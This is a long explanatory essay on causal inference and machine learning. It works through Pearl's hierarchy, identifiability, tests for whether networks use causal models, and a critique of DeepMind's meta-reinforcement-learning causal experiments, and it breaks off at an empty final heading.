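# Judging whether neural networks that predict the results of interventions reason causally

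## Observing, intervening and why the difference matters for neural networks

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease or whether a higher price will cut sales. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Most networks learn to predict, and prediction often needs no knowledge of causes. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) retell the example of storks in Europe, where regions with more storks also have higher human birth rates. A program can therefore predict births from storks quite well, but a government that imported storks would not raise the birth rate.

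Some networks predict what happens when somebody deliberately changes one part of a system, even when that system was not in their training data. Such a network may have learned something about cause and effect, or it may rely on memory, correlation, or a shortcut that happens to work in the test. To tell these possibilities apart, we first need to distinguish between watching a system and changing it.

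### Exercise, age and health

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference between observing and intervening with three variables: a person's age, exercise and heart health. Age affects both exercise and heart health, and exercise affects heart health. A causal graph shows these relationships with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and it has no cycles. A causal model is the graph together with the rule, or the probabilities, by which each variable depends on its direct causes.

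Some invented probabilities turn the exercise graph into a causal model.

| | Share of population | Share who exercise | Healthy, among exercisers | Healthy, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Old | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Suppose we observe 1,000 such people without intervening. Of the 500 who exercise, 400 are young, of whom 320 are healthy, and 100 are old, of whom 40 are healthy, so 360 (72%) are healthy in total. Of the 500 who do not exercise, 100 are young, of whom 70 are healthy, and 400 are old, of whom 120 are healthy, so 190 (38%) are healthy in total. The share of healthy people is therefore 34 percentage points higher among those who exercise.

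Now suppose a government makes everybody exercise. This is an intervention: it sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. The standard notation is do(X=x), here do(exercise). In the graph the arrow from age to exercise disappears, because age no longer has any influence on who exercises, and everything else stays as it was. Of the 500 young people 400 will be healthy, and of the 500 old people 200, so 60% in all. Had the government banned exercise instead, the figure would be 350 + 150 = 500, or 50%. Exercise is therefore worth 10 points. (Compared with the population as it stands, where 550 people are healthy, compulsory exercise gains only 5, since half the people exercise already.)

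The other 24 points of the observed gap come from age. Exercisers are mostly young, and young people are healthier whether or not they exercise. Age is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Here it makes a real effect look larger, but it would produce a gap even if exercise did nothing.

The 60% follows from what statisticians call the adjustment formula:

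P(healthy | do(exercise)) = Σ P(healthy | exercise, age) × P(age) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

The sum runs over the two ages. The ordinary conditional probability, the one that describes the people who happen to exercise, is nearly the same sum:

P(healthy | exercise) = Σ P(healthy | exercise, age) × P(age | exercise) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.72

The two sums differ only in the last factor. The first uses the age mix of the whole population, and the second uses the age mix of the exercisers. Every number in the first sum comes from observational data, meaning records of a system left alone. If the causal graph is right, nobody has to collect interventional data, meaning records of a system in which someone set a variable from outside.

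Confounding can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment as well as exaggerate it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease that some people resist naturally. Only resistant people show a certain symptom, and doctors who see the symptom usually prescribe a drug. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so the drug looks excellent. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug kills patients without resistance, but this is hard to see in the records because doctors mostly give it to patients who would have lived anyway.

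### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as how likely a person who exercises is to be healthy (72%). Questions of intervention concern the result of an action, such as what share of people would be healthy if everyone exercised (60%). Counterfactual questions, at the top level, ask what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. For example, would a woman who died of a heart attack have lived if she had exercised more?

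Even a good experiment would not answer this last kind of question, because nobody can run the woman's life again. Bareinboim and colleagues show how much an experiment can leave open. If half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a randomised trial survive, the treatment may do nothing. But the trial would give exactly the same percentages if half of all patients survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A patient who had the treatment and died would have died anyway under the first explanation, whereas under the second the treatment killed her. Adding more patients to the trial would not help to decide between the two explanations.

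Answering a counterfactual question requires a causal model and a further step. Dasgupta and colleagues describe first using what happened to estimate characteristics specific to the person (such as her blood pressure, given that she had a heart attack), then recomputing her health with those characteristics fixed and her exercise changed.

### What observational data leave open

The gap between the first two levels matters most for judging a network, and the exercise example shows how large it can be. Suppose we reverse the arrow between exercise and health, so that people exercise because they feel well enough to. Suppose also that about 82% of the healthy young and 73% of the unhealthy young exercise, compared with about 25% of the healthy old and 18% of the unhealthy old. Up to rounding, this causal model yields the same records as the first one, with every combination of age, exercise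 and health in the same proportion. But in this model compulsory exercise changes nobody's health, and 55% of people are healthy with or without it. In the first model, it has an effect of ten percentage points. Even a million more records would not show which model is right, because both models yield the same records.

A causal quantity is identifiable when the available data and assumptions determine a single value for it. The effect of exercise is identifiable if we assume the original graph, but not without some such assumption. Stith and colleagues list the conditions people usually rely on when they use the adjustment formula. Once age is taken into account, nothing else may influence both exercise and health. Each age group must contain some people who exercise and some who do not. One person's exercise must not affect another person's health, and "exercise" must mean one definite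 thing. The first condition is the weak point because observational data cannot test it. Pearl makes the same point about a graph of this shape. The graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it rules out no pattern in the data, and trust in the answer must rest entirely on the assumptions.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observational data almost never settle every interventional question. Their causal hierarchy theorem compares causal models over the same observable variables, with no cycles and finitely many values for each variable. Two models agree at a level of the hierarchy if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. If intervention collapsed into association, observational data would settle every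 interventional question. The theorem is that, for a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse anywhere in the hierarchy is zero.

Observational data never determine the effects of every intervention, whatever the underlying model. If a model's variables depend on one another, one can build a second model by deleting every arrow between the observed variables and letting a single hidden variable set them all. The second model reproduces every correlation, but in it no intervention on one observed variable affects another. If the original model has no dependences, one can add a causal effect that doesn't show up in the observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that looks unrelated to recovery in the observational data but would raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters if everyone received it. The results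 of interventions can settle every counterfactual question, but only in exceptionally simple systems, such as one variable that copies another exactly. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses topology to reach a similar result, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of causal models, which in mathematics means a negligibly small one.

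The theorem rules out learning causes from observational data alone, but it doesn't rule out learning them from observational data combined with suitable assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as proof that observational data can never reveal causes, and much of their field consists of working out which assumptions, added to which data, make which quantities identifiable. Because the theorem concerns the information in the data, cleverness and computing power make no difference to the limit, which is the same for a statistician with a pencil as for a network with a trillion adjustable numbers.

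### Pearl's argument about networks, and the reply

Pearl had applied the hierarchy to machine learning two years before that proof appeared. He argued that a learning machine is tuned to a stream of data and that whatever it optimises, "however noble or sophisticated", is a property of those data. As long as nothing in the process refers to the world outside the data, he said, the machine stays at the level of association. Some researchers had objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it tries to avoid overfitting. Pearl replied that the choice of objective does not matter. In the exercise example, a better fit to the observational records gives a better estimate of the 72% figure, but no improvement in fit will make the estimate 60%.

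For a network that receives observational data and no causal assumptions, this is right. The trouble is that the argument runs together two things, learning by prediction from data that one merely receives and learning from observational data. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, accept the hierarchy and object at exactly this point. A learner can be entirely passive while the data it receives describe interventions. Their example is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice eats a cake in order to find out whether it will make her grow or shrink; a reader learns the result without touching the cake. (They also trained a small network on made-up text about interventions and looked for causal models inside it.)

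The exercise example illustrates the reply. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each of 1,000 people, makes 500 of them exercise and stops the other 500 from exercising, then records who is healthy at the end. About 300 people in the first group will be healthy, and 250 in the second. A network that only predicts the entries in this record will estimate the chance of being healthy at 60% for people who exercise and 50% for those who don't. It has fitted a curve, as Pearl describes, but the curve gives the effect of an intervention because the coin tosses had already cut the arrow from age to exercise.

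Passive data can teach a learner how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate the recorded actions of an expert, who first intervened on each of five variables in turn and then chose the best intervention for reaching some goal. When the network could run its own experiments on new systems, it found and used causal links that were absent from all its training records. It had learned the procedure from passive data, but it still needed to intervene on each new system to learn how that system worked.

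Pearl has since softened his position considerably. Interviewed by Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that the restrictions no longer hold when the data are text, since "text may contain information on levels two and three." He put reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its own actions bring, at "level one and three-fourths". Such a program learns the effects of moves it has tried, but in his view it needs a causal model to infer the effects of an untried move or of two moves made together. He also said that the language model ChatGPT had no causal model. His view of such systems has changed little since. In a podcast interview covered by 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), he attributed a large part of their causal answers to human knowledge already in the training data.

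This later position concerns what networks do with causal information, so the hierarchy theorem can neither support nor refute it. The theorem limits what can be concluded from a body of data. When the data include interventions, the theorem doesn't determine what a network trained on them has learned. Two networks could both be trained on the coin-toss experiment, with everyone's age recorded, and both answer 60% and 50%. One might have stored only those two percentages, while the other learned the effect of exercise at each age and how to combine the ages. Their answers for the original population would be identical. But in a town where 70% of the people are old, the correct answers are 52% and 42%, and the first network would still answer 60% and 50%.

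## Stating which claim is being tested

Whether either of the two networks trained on the coin-toss experiment "reasons causally" depends on what those words mean. People use them for at least four different claims:

1. Accuracy: the network correctly predicts the results of interventions on systems it met in training.
2. Generalisation: it does the same for systems it did not meet.
3. Recoverability: its answers about a new system fit together so well that someone who sees nothing else can work out a causal model from them.
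4. Use: a causal model inside the network produces the answers.

The claims grow stronger down the list, and evidence for one of them is not enough to establish the next.

### From right answers to an internal model

In the exercise example, answers of 60% and 50% support the claim of accuracy, while the observational figures, 72% and 38%, count against it. The network that stored only two percentages would pass this test but fail a test of generalisation such as the older town. A harder test uses a held-out structure, which is a causal graph or causal link used only for testing. The claim of generalisation fails if the network's score on new systems is no better than the associative baseline, which is the best score a predictor can reach using every correlation but no information about causal direction.

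Correct answers about new systems may still fit more than one causal graph. The philosopher Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, gives the example of birth control pills, which directly raise the risk of blood clots but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, another cause of clots. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly. A network that predicts no change in blood clots if everyone takes the pill is right, but its answer fits equally well with a graph in which no path leads from the pill to blood clots. To find the direct arrow, we must ask about two interventions at once, such as giving women the pill while preventing pregnancy by other means.

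Recoverability therefore requires correct and mutually consistent answers to a wide range of questions. If a network predicts that making people exercise would improve their health, and also that improving their health would make them exercise more, no graph without cycles fits both predictions. A network can score 95% and still contradict itself like this. An extracted graph may also be wrong, and Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, thinks this is likely when the network was built only to predict. He describes a method that trains a separate network for each candidate graph, then picks the graph whose network best imitates the observational data. In 100 runs on the same data, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times.

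A network that correctly predicts the outcome of every intervention may still not use a causal model, because a lookup table could give the same answers. Take a system of ten variables, each either on or off. An experimenter can leave each variable alone, switch it on or switch it off, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible interventions, counting the one that changes nothing. We could work out the causal model from a table of all their outcomes, but nothing in the table corresponds to an arrow (a direct effect of one variable on another). If one arrow disappeared from the real system, thousands of entries would have to change. If no variable has more than two direct causes, a causal model of the same system needs at most 40 probabilities, four for each variable, and losing an arrow would change only the few that belong to one variable.

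If altering the part of a network that seems to represent one arrow in a causal graph changes only the answers that depend on that arrow, that is evidence that the network uses that part to produce those answers. If no answers change, the part probably does not produce them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that an observer can read from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) from information that the network causally uses. Probes, small models trained to read a quantity from the activations, can establish only that the information is there.

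### Rival explanations

Before accepting any of the four claims, we have to consider other explanations for the network's success. The simplest is a memorised table of outcomes. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines memorisation in terms of description length. A hypothesis H captures something real in the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out, and L(D) is the number needed to list the data outright. A memorised table saves no bits, because it grows with every new example. Freeborn also suggests a practical test: change something that should make no difference, such as the labels on the variables, and see whether the predictions stay the same.

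A network may also rely on correlation alone. In the exercise example, it would predict 72%, and we would see the error. But if young and old people were equally likely to exercise, 60% of those who exercise would be healthy, which is also the correct answer for compulsory exercise. A test that includes only systems where the two answers match cannot detect a network that relies on correlation alone.

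Some networks receive the results of a few experiments on a new system before answering questions about it. They can use a shortcut, such as repeating whichever action had the best result in those experiments. This often works even on systems the network was not trained on, and it requires no representation of how the variables affect one another. It fails when none of the experiments matches the question, for example when the question is about the effect of two drugs together but the experiments tested each drug alone.

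Language models can repeat causal statements from text, which is why some critics call them "causal parrots". In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model might associate the words "fire" and "smoke" without understanding that fire causes smoke.

Finally, amortised inference means training a network to give directly the answer that a slow explicit calculation would give. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) contrasts traditional methods, which solve each inference problem separately, with an amortised network, which learns one function from observations to answers and reuses it. In the exercise example, the slow calculation is the adjustment formula. An amortised network would take in the records and output 60%, perhaps with no step that corresponds to the formula's sum over ages.

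### Whether the inner form matters

It is debatable whether amortised inference is a rival explanation, since the network is right because it has learned to reproduce the results of a causal calculation. According to *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), something like this happens in meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples without changing its weights (the adjustable numbers). With enough training, the network's activity encodes a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the task, and the network updates this summary almost as well as the laws of probability allow. For the coin-toss experiment, the summary could be the number of healthy and unhealthy people of each age, with and without exercise.

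On one view, a system that computes the right answers about interventions across new cases is reasoning causally, whatever goes on inside it. We judge people this way. Woodward thinks hardly anyone without special training consciously represents the technical definition of an intervention, but that many people reason in accordance with it at least some of the time. In an experiment he describes, people learned that A causes B and B causes C. They then heard either that someone had prevented B or only that B had not happened. They judged A more likely when told that someone had prevented B. They were right, because B's absence is evidence that A did not happen unless someone prevented B.

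The same issue arises with language models. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models by asking them to identify causes in diagrams of neurons that trigger or block one another. The models' answers were often indistinguishable from the results of real step-by-step reasoning. The paper nevertheless predicts that some people will deny that this technology reasons causally, whatever the tests show.

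On the opposing view, a system reasons causally only if it has separable internal parts that represent causes and that it can recombine. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) objects that a language model writing out its reasoning only extends its word-by-word prediction and does not run interventions on a causal model. The paper also presents as undisputed the view that current systems do not reason causally in Pearl's sense, but this overstates the agreement. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ties understanding to internal organisation in three stages. A network first forms concepts that connect the different appearances of one thing, then learns facts that link those concepts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the highest stage, it replaces memorised facts with a compact "circuit" that connects them.

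Freeborn's position is somewhere in between. He requires an internal model that tracks the relevant property without memorising it, and a stable connection between that model and the real system. The network itself, not just an outside investigator, must also be able to derive predictions from the model. For causal understanding, the model would have to track P(Y | do(X=x)) and not merely P(Y | X=x), though he does not develop this case. He does not require explicit symbols, since a physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. He expects most networks to have a "fractured" understanding, made of many locally reliable fragments rather than the few reusable principles a scientist would want.

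The dispute is partly about words, but a system's internal structure also matters in practice, because a system with separable parts should cope with changes that its training never covered. If a new medicine stopped age from affecting health, someone with an explicit causal model could change only the rule for health. An amortised network might handle this only if its training had included similar changes. *Foundation Posteriors* provides evidence that such networks can generalise well across the family of models they trained on, including ones they never saw, but this doesn't show that they would generalise to other families. *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition* (Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) also lists flexibility as a difference between meta-learned networks and explicit models written as computer programs.

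Within the family of tasks a network was trained on, its behaviour may not show whether it uses amortised inference or explicit calculation. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learning can produce learners whose predictions are identical to those of the best possible explicit calculation. Amortised inference is therefore one way to achieve both accuracy and generalisation. It conflicts with the claim that the network uses a causal model only if the network reaches its answers without internally representing the variables and their connections. The training method does not settle this, because a network that learns to imitate the explicit calculation may or may not build a causal graph.

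### Relations that hold whoever acts

Judging by behaviour requires a demanding standard, and Woodward offers one. On his interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Barometer readings and storms go together because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. An intervention on X must be able to affect Y only through X. It need not be carried out by a person, so a gust of wind can be one. Nor is a free human action always an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely chooses to set the needle according to the air pressure, in which case the needle would still predict storms.

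Woodward distinguishes three kinds of learner. An egocentric learner grasps only what its own actions do. An agent causal learner also learns from what others do. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* (Gärdenfors and Lombard, 2018) gives the example of a young chimpanzee who watches her mother crack a nut with a stone and grasps that she could do the same. A fully causal learner understands that the same relation can hold when nobody acts. Woodward quotes Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who imagine an ape that sees the wind shake fruit from a tree for the first time. They think most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch itself.

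The natural test is whether a learner can act on what it has only watched. In a study that Yiu and colleagues describe, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car themselves. Other toddlers saw the car move on its own. They looked towards the light, so they had apparently learned to predict it, but they did not push the car. Children begin to act on events like this at around four.

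Reinforcement learning is close to Woodward's egocentric kind. Yiu and colleagues follow him in calling it a narrow form of causal learning, and Gopnik, one of the group, does the same in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*. Unlike learning by association, it connects actions with results, but it typically covers only the learner's own actions and the rewards that follow. They propose also rewarding a learner for "empowerment", the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If someone tries every setting equally often, a dimmer with eight reliable brightness levels scores three bits, an ordinary light switch scores one, and a dial that sets the brightness at random scores zero.

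Gopnik argues that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that more empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one. The second claim is harder to accept as evidence of anything beyond accuracy, because a memorised list of eight settings and their eight brightness levels is enough to achieve all three bits of empowerment. An experiment by Yiu and colleagues required more than memorisation. They showed 80 children and 120 adults machines that made stars, including one in which a larger slot always produced a larger star. They then asked for a dim light bulb, which no participant had seen the machines make. About 48% of the children and 69% of the adults chose a suitable slot, compared with 17% expected by chance.

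Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, tested whether a network could apply what it learned by watching to its own actions. He notes that the agent's actions in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments were already interventions on the variables of the causal graph, whereas an animal or a robot has to find out which of its movements amount to an intervention.

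The first experiment used three flashing pixels in a blurred image. In some trials the first pixel triggered the second and the second triggered the third, while in others the first triggered both, the third after a longer delay. The network had to identify which pattern produced the sequence, which was impossible from undisturbed sequences because they look the same in both cases. When outside disturbances sometimes switched on a pixel and a marker showed where, the network learned the task in a few thousand trials, compared with about 50,000 without the markers.

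The main test was an "escape room", a five-by-five grid with buttons on three sides and a door on the fourth. Only one button worked in each trial. For 20 steps, the agent's actions had no effect, and it watched a white box bounce randomly between the buttons and occasionally open the door. The agent then had 10 steps to move a grey box to the working button and get to the door, which stayed open for only five steps. This was too little time to try each button in turn, and copying the white box's random path would not have worked either. After about 200,000 training trials, the agent succeeded a high proportion of the time.

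Lansdell regards this transfer from observation to action as a key sign of causal learning. The transfer is real but small, because all the agent had to learn by watching was which of three buttons worked, and a red signal appeared when the white box touched the working one. It had learned everything else, including what buttons do, from its own earlier trials, whereas Tomasello and Call's ape has had no such practice. The agent could succeed by applying a shortcut to a remembered event, such as "go to where the red appeared, then go to the door." Lansdell acknowledges that he did not test whether the agent could pick out separate objects and learn to manipulate each one. He also reports no trials with a button in a new place, where a rule tied to the three familiar positions would fail.

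## The meta-reinforcement-learning experiments and what they leave open

Lansdell's escape-room agent may have succeeded by remembering one event and acting on it. The same doubt applies to the experiments he wanted to extend. In those experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained networks to investigate small causal systems and then predict the result of an intervention. They described this as, to their knowledge, the first direct demonstration that causal reasoning can arise from model-free reinforcement learning. Model-free training only makes rewarded actions more likely and contains no description of how the environment works.

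### Two loops of learning

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* illustrates meta-learning with a biologist who has measured three insects of a newly discovered species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Suppose that the average lengths of species are spread around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best prediction is then about 13.8 cm. The average of the three measurements, 14.3 cm, is too high because species that long are uncommon. A network trained on many invented species learns to make this correction without being programmed to do so.

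In the outer loop of learning, training slowly adjusts the weights over many species. In the inner loop, the trained network takes in the lengths from a single species one at a time and updates the summary in its activations. Meta-reinforcement learning has the same two loops, but the outer loop uses rewards instead of prediction errors, and the network can choose actions that affect what it sees next.

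Dasgupta and colleagues used a long short-term memory network with 192 hidden units. Such networks are recurrent, meaning that their activations at each step feed into the next. At each step, the network received the values of the variables it could observe, its previous action and the previous reward, and it produced a probability for each action it could take.

People disagree about whether the inner loop is really learning. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* argued over whether such a network gives rise to a separate learning algorithm or is just "conditioning on observations". For a causal claim, it matters more whether the activations carry a causal graph from step to step or only a list of readings.

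### The task

Each episode used one causal system of five variables, X1 to X5. Arrows could run only from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, which prevents cycles and leaves ten possible arrows. Each possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means no arrow, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. Each variable's value was the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network never received X1's value, so X1 could act as a hidden confounder.

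The network had four steps to gather information. In the interventional version, it picked one of the four visible variables at each step, the environment set that variable to +5, and the network observed the resulting values of the others. In the fifth step, the quiz, the environment set a randomly chosen visible variable to −5 and indicated which one. The network then picked a variable and received its value as a reward, so the best choice was the variable with the highest value under the intervention.

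A network that picks at random will pick the variable at −5 a quarter of the time and otherwise get 0 on average, for an average reward of −1.25. Avoiding that variable raises the average to 0. Two simpler learners scored close to these values. One that ignored its inputs averaged −1.247, and one that used the current input but had no memory averaged 0.080. To score well above zero, a network has to use information from the first four steps.

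For the test, Dasgupta and colleagues chose 12 graphs at random and kept them out of training, along with every graph that differed from one of them only in how its variables were numbered. This left 408 graphs for testing, each with four possible quizzes, for a total of 1,632 test episodes. They trained eight copies of each network and froze the weights before testing. Because the test graphs were held out of training, memorised answers cannot explain the scores. But each single arrow, with either sign, had appeared in more than 19,000 training graphs, so only the combinations were new.

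### One quiz worked through

To see how a quiz can separate correlation from causation, take the following system, and suppose for simplicity that all five variables are visible:

X2 = X1

X3 = −X1

X4 = X1 − X2

X5 = X3 − X1

Each variable also has its own noise, of equal size, and X1 is nothing but noise. The quiz sets X2 to −5.

Someone who knows only the correlations will treat this as if X2 had turned out to be −5 by itself. Since X2 is the sum of two equally variable parts, X1 and its own noise, the best guess is that each contributed half, which puts X1 at −2.5. Then X3 should be 2.5, X4 −2.5 + 5 = 2.5, and X5 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, so X5 seems to be the best choice.

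But the environment set X2 from outside, so its value gives no information about X1. The means of X1, X3 and X5 are still 0. Only X4 depends on X2, and its mean is 0 − (−5) = 5.

| | X1 | X3 | X4 | X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value if X2 happens to be −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Mean if somebody sets X2 to −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Picking X5 earns 0 on average, and picking X4 earns 5. The associative baseline in these experiments does the calculation in the first row, using the exact correlations of each system.

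### Results of the three experiments

In the first experiment, the networks could observe but not intervene. Some saw ordinary samples from the system. Others saw "conditional" samples, for which the network named a variable and the environment showed it a case in which that variable happened to be 5. Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explain the difference with smoking and cancer in *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a shorter version of the work for a 2019 workshop. Ordinary samples are like records of random people, conditional samples are like records of people chosen because they smoke heavily or not at all, and interventions are like a randomised trial. In the experiment, 5 is 50 standard deviations from the mean for a variable with no causes, so nobody would ever come across such a case, and the environment had to generate it from the formula. The data still count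 as observational because the environment did not cut the chosen variable off from its causes.

The network that chose its own conditional samples earned more reward than the associative baseline (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵, meaning that if the two were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about six times in 100,000). It had only four samples, whereas the baseline knew the correlations exactly. The advantage appeared only when the quiz variable had at least one direct cause. Causal inference should produce this pattern, because setting a variable that has no causes has the same implications for everything else as observing it. In the workshop version, Dasgupta and colleagues divided the cases further and found a significant advantage only where no hidden confounder was involved. When X1 confounds the quiz variable, observational data do not in general determine the answer.

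The networks that saw ordinary samples did worse than the network that saw conditional samples, though they improved when episodes were four times as long. Choosing which samples to see was only slightly better than getting them at random (p = 0.003).

The second experiment allowed real interventions. Overall, the interventional network did only slightly better than the one with conditional samples, and the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06). But interventions should help most where X1 confounds the quiz variable, so those cases are a better test than the average, and in them the interventional network was clearly ahead (p = 10⁻⁵). It also did better than a network whose interventions were random, and in the workshop version it scored close to a baseline given the true causal model.

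In the third experiment, the agent had to answer a counterfactual question about which variable would have been highest in the last information step if the environment had set the quiz variable to −5 instead of intervening as it did. The environment reused the noise from that step in the quiz. This noise plays the role that the woman's blood pressure plays in the method Dasgupta and colleagues describe for the heart-attack question. One can recover a variable's noise by subtracting the contributions of its causes from its value.

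The counterfactual network earned more than the interventional one (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), again in the cases where the theory predicts a difference. An intervention moves variables by about 5, while noise moves them by about 0.1, so the noise changes which choice is best only when two or more variables tie for the highest mean. When there was no tie, the two networks did equally well. The difference in reward is small. According to the workshop version, most ties occur near 0. If three variables without causes tie at 0, knowing their noise raises the average reward from 0 to about 0.085.

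Two further runs tested harder systems. One had six variables, with about 14 million possible graphs. Scores again rose from ordinary samples to conditional samples, then interventions, then counterfactuals. The other run used a non-linear rule, in which a variable's mean was the average of w(X + X²) over its direct causes, where X is the cause's value and w is the weight of its arrow. The interventional network again beat the networks that only observed and the one that intervened at random.

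From these results, Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that their networks had "learned to perform do-calculus", the formal rules for deriving the effects of interventions, from which the adjustment formula follows. They were rightly more cautious in the workshop version, where they described the first experiment as showing behaviour "consistent with learning about cause and effect to some extent".

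### Remembering a reading and reversing its sign

The quiz set a variable to −5 rather than +5 so that the network could not succeed by memorising what it had seen in the information steps. This precaution does not work in a linear system, because reversing the sign of an intervention reverses its effect on every other variable. If setting X2 to +5 moves X4 to −5, then setting X2 to −5 will move X4 to +5. The four information steps were just enough to set each of the four visible variables to +5 once. A network could do that and store the four sets of readings. When told that X2 had been set to −5, it would look up the readings from the step when X2 was +5 and pick the variable that had been lowest.

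In the worked quiz, setting X2 to +5 gives average readings of 0 for X3, −5 for X4 and 0 for X5. The lowest is X4, which is the right answer. The rule requires no graph, and it does not distinguish direct from indirect effects or combine the results of two steps.

This rule could account for the interventional scores, but that is an inference from the published set-up, since nobody showed that the networks used it. Dasgupta and colleagues partly concede the point in the workshop version. They note that if the network intervened on the quiz variable earlier, the quiz values are, apart from noise, the negatives of values it has already seen, and they suggest that the networks may exploit this.

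The rule also explains the details of the second experiment. Each stored reading comes from an intervention, so the rule should do nearly as well with hidden confounders as without them. It also explains why choosing interventions beats making them at random. Four random choices from four variables miss the quiz variable (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of the time, which leaves no reading to look up. The "informative" experiments that the network learned to make may therefore amount to setting each variable once.

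A discrepancy between the two versions of the work suggests the same conclusion. In the main paper, the interventional network beats the conditional one only where there is a hidden confounder. In the workshop version, it also does better without one, even though both kinds of data are then enough to answer the question. Dasgupta and colleagues say this is because the interventional network can reverse a single reading, whereas the conditional network has to combine several.

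A similar rule would handle the counterfactual quiz. In a linear system, the value of a variable A when somebody sets F to x is

A = T × x + R

where T is the total effect of F on A, and R is the part that comes from noise. Two variables tie in the quiz when they have the same T. The gap between them is then the difference between their values of R, whatever the value of F. Whichever of the two was higher in the last information step will therefore be higher in the quiz too, provided that the intervention in that step affected neither of them. A network can make sure of this by leaving X5 until last, since no arrow ever leads out of X5. So it can use reversed readings to find the leading candidates and the last readings to break ties, and it never has to work out anyone's noise. Dasgupta and colleagues do not report which variable their network set last, which would have been a useful clue.

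An even simpler rule works in the non-linear run. Changing the sign of a cause no longer changes the sign of its effect there, so the network can skip the reversal and pick the variable that was highest when the quiz variable was at +5. By the published formula, a variable with a single direct cause and a weight of 1 has a mean of 5 + 25 = 30 when that cause is at +5, and −5 + 25 = 20 when it is at −5. With a weight of −1, the means are −30 and −20. One step further down a chain of positive arrows, the means are 930 and 420, so the signs still agree. The run with six variables is linear, and reversing the sign works as well there as with five, provided that there is a step for each visible variable.

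The shortcut does not explain why the network beat the associative baseline in the first experiment. That network's inputs during an episode never included the result of an intervention. If it stored the values that occurred when X2 happened to be +5 and reversed their signs, it would get the expected values for when X2 happens to be −5, which are in the first row of the table. It would then pick X5 and receive a reward of zero. Reversing conditional samples can therefore at best match the associative baseline.

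This makes the comparison between a network that received only observational data and a formula that used every correlation the best evidence in the set for causal inference, but the evidence is narrow. Dasgupta and colleagues left the conditional networks out of the non-linear run because the samples were hard to calculate, and they report no associative baseline for the six-variable graphs. An advantage that correlations can't explain has therefore been shown only for linear systems of five variables.

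### What the numbering gives away

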